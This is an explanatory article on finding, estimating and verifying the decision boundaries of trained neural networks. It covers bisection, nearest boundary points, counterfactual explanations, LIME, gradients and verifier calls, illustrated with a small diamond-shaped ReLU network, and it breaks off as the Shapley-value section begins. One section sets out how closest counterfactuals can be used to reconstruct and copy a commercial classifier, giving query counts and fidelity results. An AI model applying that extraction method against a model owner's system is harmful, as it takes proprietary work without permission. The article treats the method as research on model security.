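# Explaining and verifying the decision boundaries of neural networks after training

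## Decision boundaries, queries and a small worked network

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan applicant's record, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier takes its input as a list of numbers, called features, computes a score for each label, and returns the label with the highest score. If two labels tie, a rule has to pick one; the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) choose the lowest-numbered label. With only two labels, a single score is enough, and the network returns the positive label if the score exceeds a chosen threshold and the negative label otherwise.

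A classifier assigns a label to every possible input, which divides the input space into regions. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. For a classifier with one score, *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) defines it as the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold. With two features, this set is normally a line or curve that is easy to plot. Greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels have 784 features, so the boundary is a surface of 783 dimensions, which is too many to plot.

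Many practical questions about a classifier are about where its decision boundary lies near a particular input. A rejected loan applicant wants to know which change to the application would have led to approval. An engineer who puts a traffic-sign classifier in a car wants to know whether a little dirt on a stop sign can make the classifier mistake it for another sign.

### Why ReLU units give flat pieces

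A feedforward network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to each resulting number. The most common choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise.

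Four such units are enough to build a network with a boundary that fits on a napkin. It has two features, x1 and x2, and one hidden layer that computes ReLU(x1), ReLU(−x1), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2). The first two always add up to |x1|, and the other two to |x2|. The output layer subtracts all four from 1:

f(x1, x2) = 1 − |x1| − |x2|

The label is positive where f is above 0, so the boundary is the diamond |x1| + |x2| = 1, with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The input to explain is (0.5, 0.2), where f = 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so its label is positive.

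The edges of the diamond are straight because f is linear within each quadrant. When x1 and x2 are both positive, ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2) are on, the other two units contribute nothing, and f is 1 − x1 − x2. When x1 is negative and x2 is positive, f is 1 + x1 − x2, and the other two quadrants follow the same pattern. Each quadrant is a linear region, a part of input space on which a ReLU network computes a single linear function. A linear function of two features equals zero along a straight line, which gives one edge per quadrant. The corners are on the axes, where one unit switches off and another switches on.

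The weights determine the gradient, or slope, inside a region. Grigsby and Lindsey compute it for networks of any depth by setting the weights of every unit that is off to zero, then multiplying the weight matrices. At (0.5, 0.2) the gradient is (−1, −1), so raising either feature by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.01.

Larger ReLU networks work in the same way. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, describe the linear regions as polyhedra that fill the input space, with the function bending only where two of them meet. Degenerate cases aside, the decision boundary within any region it crosses is a piece of a flat plane, or of a plane's higher-dimensional equivalent. This also holds for many labels, since the boundary between two labels lies where their scores tie, and the difference between two linear functions is linear. A second-layer unit receives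 numbers that the first layer has already bent, so the line along which it switches has kinks and can even cross itself. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) notes that such a line changes direction only where it meets the switching line of a unit in an earlier layer. The whole decision boundary consists of flat pieces joined at the edges of linear regions. Networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, have curved boundaries instead.

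The diamond network is more regular than any network training would produce. Its four units switch along only two distinct lines, the axes, so they make only four regions, whereas four lines in general position would divide the plane into eleven regions. Gaines and Bi exclude such coincidences from their theorems because weights drawn at random have probability zero of producing them. They also report that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes a full map infeasible for most networks.

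The diamond network could not be much smaller. Grigsby and Lindsey prove that if no hidden layer has more units than the network has inputs, then the boundary and the regions on either side of it are each either empty or unbounded. A network with two inputs therefore cannot enclose a diamond using hidden layers of two units, however many layers it has.

### Post-hoc methods and levels of access

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, contrasts post-hoc methods, which explain a network after training without altering it, with ante-hoc methods, which build the explanation into the network at design or training time. A post-hoc explanation may be global, about the whole model, or local, about its behaviour at one input such as (0.5, 0.2).

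*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that all post-hoc methods rely on auxiliary approximations instead of the model's own computation. The objection applies to surrogates, which are simple models fitted to the network's outputs and interpreted in its place, but not to every method used after training. For example, a program that reads the weights and proves a statement about them works on the network's own computation.

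How someone can explain or verify a trained network depends on what they can see of it. The four levels of access below differ in what a query at the input (0.5, 0.2) returns.

| Access | What comes back at (0.5, 0.2) | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | "positive" | Trial and error: change the input and see whether the label changes |
| Scores | 0.3 | Distance from the threshold; slopes estimated from small steps |
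| Gradients | (−1, −1) | The slope in every feature at once |
| Full weights | All weights and biases | Exact calculation, and proofs about whole regions |

Someone who can see only a network's scores can recover the gradient by comparing scores at nearby points. In the diamond network, this takes three evaluations. The score f is 0.3 at (0.5, 0.2), 0.29 at (0.51, 0.2) and 0.29 at (0.5, 0.21), so both slopes are −1. An image with 784 features would need 785 evaluations, while someone with access to gradients needs one backward pass through the network.

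Methods differ in how much access to the model they need. Of the methods that the benchmark *OpenXAI* (2022) implements, four use gradients and so need access to the model's internals, while LIME and SHAP, two popular ways of scoring features, do not. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) reviews algorithms that look for a nearby input with a different label. Most of them use gradients, and those that use a mathematical solver need the complete internals. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (2019) points out that computing gradients requires full access to the parameters, which commercial providers usually don't give for models behind an online interface.

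These levels of access are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box, but "grey-box" is used inconsistently. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), it means a limited view of a system's inner workings, such as its neuron activations or the probabilities from which it samples its output. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it covers logs, prompts and records of tool use, but none of the model's internals. Because the term is ambiguous, it is safer for an auditor to specify whether they had access to labels, scores, gradients or weights.

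Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access, in which outsiders can run any process they like on a system but cannot copy its parameters. Proofs need the weights, and an owner who refuses to hand them over might still let an auditor's program run on them.

### Queries and verifier calls

A query is a single pass of one input through the network, and its result applies only to that input.

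A verifier call is a request to a program to prove a statement about every input in a region or find a counterexample. For example, the statement might be that the diamond network returns the positive label whenever x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. This square, centred at (0.5, 0.2), lies inside one linear region, where f is 1 − x1 − x2. The smallest value of f on the square is 0.1, at the corner (0.6, 0.3), which proves the statement for every point in the square. If the square is extended by 0.06 on every side, that corner moves to (0.66, 0.36), where f is −0.02, and the statement is false. A verifier would return that corner, or another point with a negative label, as a counterexample.

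The verification literature uses "query" for this second kind of request. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) defines a "verification query" as a network, a set of inputs and a set of outputs, usually undesirable ones. The answer SAT (satisfiable) means that some input in the set produces such an output. UNSAT means that none does, so it is usually the desired answer. Query counts from two papers are comparable only if both use "query" in the same sense, because the two kinds of query take very different amounts of computation.

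How long a verifier call takes depends on the network. Elboher and colleagues note that verification is NP-complete even in simple cases, and that modern solvers can take time exponential in the number of neurons. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarises the field's annual competition, in which the time limits on one benchmark may total up to six hours, enough for six calls of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes. Many calls finish much sooner. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists a proof on a vision-transformer benchmark that took one tool 1.35 seconds and another 40.8 seconds, with no time listed for several other tools. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) states that verifier calls do not yet scale to state-of-the-art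 networks.

A call can also end without an answer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, distinguish soundness from completeness. A sound verifier never declares a false statement proved, and a complete one, given enough time, always proves or refutes the statement. Fast verifiers are often sound but incomplete, so they may return "unknown". The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and none for a timeout, but deducts 150 for an incorrect one, which reflects how much worse a wrong answer is than none.

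### Most points and every point

Bollig prints two small networks, each with two inputs and three ReLU units. The first computes the larger of its two inputs exactly. The second has weights such as 0.33 and −1.03, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. Its output is close to the maximum for some inputs but not all. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), but at (−5, −5) all three units are off and it returns 0.07, when the maximum is −5. A reader who saw only the first three results might well conclude, wrongly, that the network computes the maximum with a small error.

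Queries at sampled points support an average-case claim, which is that a statement holds for most inputs drawn from a particular distribution, or for a stated share of them. A worst-case claim is that it holds for every input in a region. An average-case claim can be true of a region where the worst-case claim is false. In the larger square around (0.5, 0.2), for example, the part with a negative label is a triangle at one corner, 1/512 of the area. The average-case claim that at least 99.8% of the square has the positive label is therefore true, but the worst-case claim that all of it does is false.

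Random queries can easily miss the triangle. If a share ε of a region violates a statement, then N independent random queries all miss the violation with probability (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 1/512 and 100 queries, that probability is about 82%. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a bound of this form to argue against a common inference in work on robustness, that no counterexample exists because the search found none. The inference is invalid however good the search is.

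An average-case claim also depends on its distribution. *ProCerDCL* (2026) uses sampling to check whether compiling a network has changed its behaviour. A "yes" bounds the probability of a violation under one specified distribution, but it allows rare violations and does not imply worst-case robustness. The kind of claim a user needs depends largely on where the inputs come from. If camera noise shifts an input at random within the square, 1/512 may be tolerable, but the size of the triangle hardly matters if an adversary chooses the shift, because the adversary will look for it.

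A single query can refute a worst-case claim if it finds a counterexample. Queries cannot prove such a claim over a region with infinitely many points unless the examiner also knows something else about the network, such as a limit on how fast the score can change. In the diamond network, the score never changes by more than the sum of the absolute changes in the two features, so the single result f(0.5, 0.2) = 0.3 is enough to prove that the label stays positive wherever the changes from that point add up to less than 0.3. That limit was derived from the weights, so an examiner without access to them has to take it on trust.

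### Three questions for any method

We can judge whether a method's claim about the boundary is true only if we know which region the claim covers. For example, "raising x1 lowers the score" is true at (0.5, 0.2) but false at (−0.5, 0.2), where raising x1 moves the input towards the centre of the diamond.

The number of queries a method needs depends on its level of access to the network, the number of features and the precision the user wants. For methods that produce proofs, the number of verifier calls also matters.

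Anyone who can query the network for labels can test the claim at more points and estimate how often it fails. If they also have the weights, they can use a verifier to try to prove the claim, provided the network is small enough for the verifier to finish.

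## Finding points on the boundary by querying the model

Anyone who can query a classifier for labels and has two inputs with different labels can find a point on its decision boundary. The straight line between the two inputs must cross the boundary, and bisection finds a crossing by querying the midpoint, keeping the half whose ends have different labels, and repeating the process on that half.

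If the line has length L, then k queries narrow the crossing down to an interval of length L/2^k. Reaching a tolerance t therefore takes log2(L/t) queries, rounded up. For a given L and t, this number doesn't depend on how many features the input has, so finding a crossing takes no more queries for an image of 784 pixels than for a point in the plane.

In the diamond network, where f = 1 − |x1| − |x2|, the input (0.5, 0.2) is positive and (1.5, 0.2) is negative. The segment between them has length 1, so bisecting it to a tolerance of 0.001 takes ten queries, since log2(1000) ≈ 9.97. The first midpoint, (1, 0.2), is negative, so the crossing lies between x1 = 0.5 and x1 = 1. The second, (0.75, 0.2), is positive, and the third, (0.875, 0.2), is negative. After ten queries, the interval is 1/1024 wide and contains the true crossing, x1 = 0.8. Ten more queries would shrink it to about a millionth.

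Using the model's scores can make the search faster. The scores at the two ends of this line are 0.3 and −0.7, so linear interpolation puts the boundary 30% of the way along, at exactly x1 = 0.8. The first estimate is correct only because the whole line lies within one linear region.

A slower alternative is to query at evenly spaced steps along the line. Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, estimate that a scan with step ε takes about 1/ε queries, compared with log(1/ε) for bisection. With their step of 1/256, a scan takes 256 queries and bisection takes eight. However, a scan can reveal that a line crosses the boundary several times, while bisection finds only one crossing. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, plotted a network's output along lines between pairs of images. Most of the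 lines between images with different labels crossed the boundary once, but some crossed it several times.

Bisection between training examples is still in use. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) applies it to pairs of examples at most 1 apart, and notes that after α halvings the point is within 1/2^α of the boundary. This is an upper bound, because another part of the boundary may be closer than the place where the line between the two examples crosses it.

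### The nearest boundary point

The crossing at (0.8, 0.2) is 0.3 from the input (0.5, 0.2). The nearest boundary point, (0.65, 0.35), is 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.21 away. It lies in the direction (1, 1), perpendicular to the edge of the diamond, so a search in the direction (1, 0) cannot find it.

If the boundary is flat and lies at distance m, a search at an angle θ to the perpendicular reaches it at distance m/cos θ. In the diamond, θ is 45 degrees. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed one, and cos θ is typically about 1/√d for d features. With 784 features, a search in a random direction that reaches a flat boundary typically travels about 28 times the shortest distance.

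Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call any point on the boundary a "flip point". They look for the closest one by minimising the distance from the input, while requiring that two labels have equal scores and no other label has a higher one. This problem is nonconvex, so a solver can settle on a point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall. They ran several solvers and found that they almost always reached the same point, although for fewer than 5% of images some solvers found a closer one. This agreement is good evidence that the point is the closest, but proving it requires the exact methods described later.

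Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested a 12-layer network with smooth activation functions that distinguished ships from planes in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, using 200 numbers per image in place of the pixels. They first checked a common shortcut, which estimates the distance to the boundary from the score and its gradient without searching for a crossing. In the diamond, this gives 0.3/√2, which is exact because f is linear between the input and the edge. On their network, the estimate was about half the true distance for images very close to the boundary, and too small by a factor of 20 or more for some images further away.

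Following the same gradient until the label changed worked much better. The crossings were on average 1.06 times as far away as the closest flip points, although for 7% of the data the search left the range of valid images before reaching the boundary. One gradient and one bisection therefore did nearly as well as a full optimisation. It is less clear whether this holds for networks with thousands of inputs because, as they point out, a smaller input space makes the closest point easier to find.

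They also compared flip points with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the label. For one image, a standard attack limited to a distance of 0.5 produced an adversarial example 0.494 away, while the closest flip point was 0.178 away. Anyone relying on the attack would have overestimated the network's robustness.

A person who receives a decision may care more about particular features than about the overall distance. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2020) varies one feature at a time and uses bisection to find where the decision flips. In an illustrative bail report, a 40-year-old unemployed man with two prior arrests would get bail if he were at least 54, or if he had no prior arrests. The smallest overall change that would get him bail combines two features, an age of 45 and one prior arrest. Similarly,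 crossing the diamond's boundary takes an increase of 0.3 in either feature alone, or 0.15 in each if both are raised.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary in many directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. Finding the nearest boundary point exactly is infeasible for deep networks, so they approximated it with a gradient-based solver. They then looked for the nearest boundary point in a direction at right angles to the first, and continued in this way for up to 50 directions. Finally, they drew 100 random mixtures of these directions and used bisection to find the boundary along each one.

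The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as the researchers added directions, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or sit on sharp spikes in the boundary. Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data, moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. The training method mattered much more than the architecture or the test accuracy. The measured distances may not hold in other directions, because the solver chose directions in which the boundary was close, and 50 directions are a small part of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The researchers also discarded crossings outside the range of valid pixel values. These could be more than half of the crossings for normally trained networks, and they may well have been the more distant ones.

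### DeepDIG and lines that enter a third region

With more than two labels, a line between two inputs can pass through the region of a third label. Suppose an examiner wants a point on the boundary between "automobile" and "bird", and the model labels the midpoint of the line "truck". Bisection can still find where the automobile region ends, but that point may not border the bird region.

Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, designed a method called DeepDIG to avoid this problem. It has three steps:

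1. Train an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, to alter automobile images slightly so that the classifier labels them as birds.
2. Train a second autoencoder to alter those results slightly so that the classifier labels them as automobiles again.
3. Bisect between the outputs of the two autoencoders until the scores for the two labels differ by less than 0.0001.

Both ends of the line are then close to the boundary, so the line is less likely to enter a third region. Karimi and colleagues compared DeepDIG with bisection between random pairs of training images and with bisection between images paired by their closeness in the network's last hidden layer. The table gives the percentage of bisections that reached the intended boundary for the digits 1 and 2 in MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits) and for automobiles and birds in CIFAR-10.

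| Network | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Closest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.66 | 79.33 | 86.48 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.19 | 48.48 | 22.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.60 | 12.06 | 13.62 |
| CIFAR-10, GoogleNet | 73.65 | 13.96 | 38.47 |

The success rates don't account for the computation used in training. Each autoencoder trains for 5,000 steps on batches of 128 images, which requires 640,000 evaluations of the classifier as well as access to its gradients. DeepDIG therefore suits a developer who wants many realistic boundary points for one pair of labels. For an outsider who needs a single point, trying more pairs would usually take less computation.

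Karimi and colleagues used the boundary points to compare networks. Along straight lines between these points, the label changed at about 3.7% of steps in the convolutional MNIST network and 1.8% in the fully connected one, which suggests that the convolutional network had a more complicated boundary.

### Estimating which way the boundary faces

A boundary point is more useful if the examiner also knows the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary at that point. The normal gives the combination of feature changes that crosses the boundary in the shortest distance. If the model returns scores, the examiner can estimate the normal the same way as the gradient, with one extra query per feature.

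If the model returns only labels, finding the normal to the boundary takes a separate line search for each feature. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) describes a procedure that starts at a boundary point and steps slightly off the boundary. For each feature i, it then finds the change α_i in that feature alone that leads back to the boundary. The normal points along (1/α_1, ..., 1/α_d), because a feature that needs only a small change must have a large component in the normal.

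In the diamond, a step back from the boundary point (0.8, 0.2) leads to (0.75, 0.2), where the score is 0.05. Raising either x1 or x2 by 0.05 returns to the boundary. The estimate is therefore (20, 20), which rescales to the correct unit normal, (0.71, 0.71). The number of line searches grows in proportion to the number of features. At ten queries per search, an image of 784 pixels needs about 7,840 queries, roughly ten times as many as with scores.

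The method assumes that the boundary is flat over the area searched, so it can fail near a corner. From (0.9, 0.01), where the score is 0.09, the examiner can reach the boundary by raising x2 by 0.09 or lowering it by 0.11. Lowering x2 leads to a different edge of the diamond. Using that crossing would give a normal of about (0.77, −0.63), whose second component has the wrong sign for the upper edge.

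Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, estimate the normal by finding a boundary point, simulating data around it and fitting a linear model. To find the point, their method takes the k training examples nearest to the input that have the opposite label, bisects the line to each, and keeps the closest crossing. In the diamond, a search from (0.5, 0.2) towards (1.5, 0.2) ends 0.3 away, but one towards (0.9, 0.9) ends at about (0.61, 0.39), only 0.22 away. Trying several lines can get close to the minimum distance of 0.21 without gradients.

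The method then generates points on both sides of the boundary, queries the model for their labels and fits a linear classifier to them. The coefficients of this classifier are the estimated normal. The number of points needed to sample densely in a sphere around the boundary point grows exponentially with the number of features, so Vlassopoulos and colleagues generate points that vary mainly along a few features at a time.

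For images, they run the search in the compressed space of an autoencoder and describe the result with attributes the user chooses. They tested this on artificial pictures of flowers, where they knew the two planes that separated the classes. The coefficients had an average cosine similarity of 0.925 with the better-matching plane, where 1 is a perfect match. A variant of LIME, which fits its linear model around the input instead of the boundary, scored 0.719. On photographs of celebrities, the directions found by the two methods reached the boundary at almost the same distance, 2.0 and 2.1, so the advantage depends on the data.

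The flower experiment used 1,000 bisections per explanation. At ten queries each, that is about 10,000 queries, not counting the simulated points. The method also needs training data and, for images, an autoencoder that preserves the classifier's labels. In both experiments, the autoencoder preserved the label for about 90% of test images, and Vlassopoulos and colleagues evaluated the explanations only on such images.

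### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed a model's decision by giving an input that the model labels differently. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved them if their income had been 10,000 higher. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) defines the closest counterfactual as the input with a different label that is nearest to the original in straight-line distance.

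Under this definition, whether a closest counterfactual exists depends on which label the classifier gives to points on the boundary. Yousefzadeh objects that there may not be one, since inputs with the other label can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary without reaching it. In the diamond, points on the boundary have the negative label, so the positive input (0.5, 0.2) has a closest counterfactual, (0.65, 0.35). A negative input has none, because for every positive point there is another slightly closer to the input. The problem goes away if boundary points count as possible answers, as they do in the definition of a flip point.

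Most practical methods search heuristically and return a counterfactual that is reasonably close. This counterfactual does change the label, and its distance is an upper limit on the distance to the closest counterfactual, but a bank that called it the smallest sufficient change could be wrong. For example, an applicant given (0.8, 0.2) as a counterfactual for the diamond network would have to make a change about 41% larger than necessary.

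The closest counterfactual also gives the normal to the boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual meets a smooth boundary at right angles. A ball growing around the input first touches the boundary at the closest counterfactual. There the ball and the boundary share a tangent plane, and the ball's radius is at right angles to that plane. The result fails at corners. For the input (1.5, 0.2), the nearest point of the diamond is the corner (1, 0), and the line to it is not at right angles to either edge.

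### Rebuilding a model from its counterfactuals

If each closest counterfactual gives a point on the boundary and the direction the boundary faces there, enough of them can reveal the whole boundary. A competitor could use them to copy a commercial model. Applicants could also pool their results to estimate their chances before applying.

Dissanayake and Dutta first consider a boundary that is smooth and encloses a convex region, one with no dents or holes. Each counterfactual defines a plane that touches the region, and n of these planes enclose it in a polytope, a shape with flat sides. They define the copy's fidelity as the share of uniformly drawn inputs that the copy and the original label the same way. For large n, the expected share of inputs they label differently shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)), where d is the number of features.

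To halve the error at this rate, an attacker has to multiply the number of queries by 2^((d−1)/2), where d is the number of features. That factor is 2 with three features, 32 with eleven and 1,024 with twenty-one. With 784 features it is about 10^118, so the guarantee is of no practical use for images. In the paper's tests on spherical boundaries, the error fell faster than the theorem predicts.

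One closest counterfactual is enough to determine the plane of a flat piece of a ReLU network's boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each cell it crosses. If k cells contain part of the boundary, the probability of a complete reconstruction from n random queries is at least 1 − k(1 − v)^n. Each of these k cells contains the closest counterfactuals for some share of the input space, and v is the smallest of these shares.

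The same argument applies to the four edges of the diamond. If the attacker draws queries uniformly from the square between −1 and 1 and receives a counterfactual for each, a quarter of the counterfactuals fall on each edge on average. After 20 queries, the probability that all four edges have appeared is at least 1 − 4(3/4)^20, or 98.7%. If the owner provides counterfactuals only for negative inputs, which fill half the square, only an eighth of the queries return a point on any given edge, and the bound drops to about 72%. This restriction is common because successful applicants rarely ask what would have led to a rejection.

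The bound is hard to use for larger networks. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of features, and Dissanayake and Dutta acknowledge they cannot calculate k or v exactly. Their general result is useful mainly for showing that boundaries are hard to copy when they have many pieces and few queries reach some of them.

In practice, an attacker would train a surrogate network on the model's answers. In an earlier attack, Aïvodji and colleagues treated counterfactuals as ordinary accepted examples. Training tends to leave a margin between the examples and the boundary, so the surrogate's boundary was misplaced. Dissanayake and Dutta mark each counterfactual as lying near the boundary, and penalise the surrogate only if its score there is below 0.5.

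They tested this on small networks trained on four tabular datasets, including income and credit records. With 400 queries and a surrogate of similar architecture, average fidelity on test data was 94% to 99%, compared with 89% to 92% for the earlier attack. The original networks had hidden layers of only 20 and 10 units, so the results are weak evidence about large models.

The new attack's effect depended heavily on the type of counterfactual. On one credit dataset, with 200 closest counterfactuals, the attack raised fidelity on uniformly drawn inputs from 93% to 95%. With counterfactuals from a method designed to produce realistic examples, the attack lowered it from 85% to 78%. This is probably because the attack relies on counterfactuals being close to the boundary, and Dissanayake and Dutta found that such methods often return points well inside the accepted region.

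### Boundaries of language models

Bisection needs a midpoint between two inputs, but two written prompts have no natural midpoint. A language model also has far more possible outputs than an image classifier has labels. In *Decision Potential Surface*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat every possible output text as a label, so the boundary consists of prompts for which the two most likely outputs are equally probable. They count about 10^169,790 possible outputs for one model with 8 billion parameters. They note that earlier studies either restricted language models to two answers or used the boundary only as a metaphor.

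One method measures how close a prompt is to a tie between two outputs. It samples K outputs, takes the two most probable, and squares the difference between their log probabilities. A value of zero means the two are tied. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The examiner needs the probability of each output as well as its text.

The bound holds only if the sample is likely to include the most probable output. If that output has a probability of one in a thousand, 10,000 samples will almost certainly include it. If its probability is one in a million, as can easily happen with long texts, 10,000 samples will miss it 99% of the time. Liang and colleagues accept this limit and suggest analysing long outputs one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

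Liang and colleagues measured the error against a reference estimate from 20,000 samples, since nobody can compute the exact value. With 10,000 samples, the error was below 64 in 90% of cases. They regard this as acceptable because the measure is a square. However, an error of 64 can make an exact tie look like a difference of 8 in the logarithms, with one output appearing about 3,000 times as probable as the other. The method may be good enough to compare large groups of prompts, but it is too imprecise to place a single prompt on the boundary.

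## Linear approximations and feature scores: LIME, gradients and Shapley values

The best-known explanation methods give each feature one number, meant to show how much it influenced the network's output at a given input, rather than returning boundary points. LIME and gradient methods estimate slopes, which describe how the score changes when a feature changes. Shapley values split the difference between the network's score and an average score, giving each feature a share. Even on the diamond network, a slope and a Shapley value can give opposite impressions of the same feature.

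### The LIME algorithm

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. It fits a simple surrogate, usually linear, to the network's scores around one input, ξ:

1. Perturb ξ to generate n samples x_1, ..., x_n.
2. Query the network for its score f(x_i) at each sample.
3. Give each sample a weight π_i that shrinks with its distance from ξ.
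4. Fit a linear model by weighted least squares and report its coefficients.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, write the last step as a search for the surrogate g that minimises

(1/n) Σ π_i (f(x_i) − g(z_i))² + Ω(g)

Here z_i is the version of the sample that the surrogate receives, which may be simpler than x_i, and Ω is a penalty that favours surrogates with few or small coefficients. The weights are π_i = exp(−‖x_i − ξ‖²/2ν²), where the bandwidth ν sets the size of the neighbourhood. A sample's weight is 0.61 at distance ν from the input and 0.01 at distance 3ν. Each sample takes one query, and Garreau and von Luxburg used between 1,000 and 10,000 per explanation.

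### How neighbourhood size changes the slopes

On the diamond network, where f = 1 − |x1| − |x2|, the true slopes at (0.5, 0.2) are (−1, −1). The simplest neighbourhood is a square centred on the input, with equal weights inside and none outside. The table shows what a linear fit converges to as the number of samples grows.

| Half-width of the square | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 | Surrogate's score at the input (true score 0.3) |
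|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.57 | 0.21 |
| 1 | −0.69 | −0.30 | −0.145 |
| 2 | −0.37 | −0.15 | −1.07 |

The smallest square lies within one linear region, so the fit is exact. The second square runs from −0.3 to 0.7 in x2, so 30% of its samples have a negative x2, where raising x2 raises the score. One straight line has to fit both sides of the bend, so its slope is too shallow.

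The surrogate misplaces the boundary. With a half-width of 0.5, its score reaches zero when x1 rises to 0.71, but the network's label doesn't flip until x1 reaches 0.8. For x2, the surrogate's score reaches zero at 0.57, but the true boundary is at 0.5. With a half-width of 1, the surrogate gives the input itself the wrong label.

A small neighbourhood can remedy this only if the network returns scores. If it returns only labels, every sample in a square of half-width 0.1 is labelled positive, and both slopes are zero. The labels contain no information about the boundary unless the neighbourhood reaches it. Vlassopoulos and colleagues therefore find a boundary point first and then fit their linear model there.

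### LIME with binned features

LIME's standard version for tabular data divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, and replaces the feature's value with 1 if the sample falls in the same bin as the input and 0 if it doesn't. Each coefficient then compares samples inside the input's bin with samples outside it, so it is less closely related to a slope.

Garreau and von Luxburg derived LIME's coefficients for a linear model with normally distributed samples. Each coefficient is, on average, the feature's true slope times a factor that depends on the bandwidth, the bins and the position of the input. Features that the model ignores therefore get coefficients near zero, but the sizes of the other coefficients are less reliable. For the model 10·x1 − 10·x2, with eight irrelevant features added, LIME returned about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, so x1 looked nearly three times as influential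 as x2 even though their slopes were equal in size.

The factor can also be zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 in the same example, x2 disappeared from the explanation and x1 kept a nonzero coefficient.

That failure depends on how LIME measures distance. Garreau and von Luxburg used the distance between the original samples, whereas the default implementation uses the distance between their binned versions. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) analyses a setting closer to the default and finds that, for linear models, the bandwidth has no effect on the size of the coefficients, but the number of bins does. In an example with ten features, going from four bins to five pushed every coefficient close to zero. This can happen when the input falls in the middle bin, because a linear function has about the same average inside that bin as outside it.

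For nonlinear models, the bandwidth matters even with binned features. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel and colleagues (2022) explained one prediction of a random forest trained on wine data. Raising the bandwidth from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. With a bandwidth of 0.1, all the coefficients were zero, because a very small bandwidth leaves only samples in the same bins as the input. The surrogate cannot distinguish these samples, so it fits a constant. Shrinking the neighbourhood therefore removes the explanation when features are binned, although it recovered the true slopes on the diamond.

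### Gradients

A gradient explanation gives the slopes at the input, so there is no neighbourhood to choose. In a ReLU network, these slopes are exact throughout the input's linear region.

Just outside that region, it can be wrong. The diamond's gradient is (−1, −1) at (0.5, 0.01) but (−1, 1) at (0.5, −0.01). These two inputs are almost identical and have the same label, but raising x2 lowers the output at the first and raises it at the second, so their explanations differ even though both are correct. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same problem with two patients who have similar cholesterol and sodium intake and receive the same diagnosis. Because the boundary near them is jagged, the most important feature is different for each patient.

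Averaging gradients over nearby points makes explanations more stable, but it again requires choosing a neighbourhood. Over the square of half-width 0.5, the average gradient is (−1, −0.4), while the fitted slopes are (−1, −0.57). Both are correct. They differ because the function bends inside the square and each method summarises it differently.

### What a Shapley value measures

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. When they are used to explain a classifier, the players are the features and the payoff is the network's score. The method needs a value v(J) for every subset J of the features. A network can't run with features missing, so the method has to fill in values for the features outside J.

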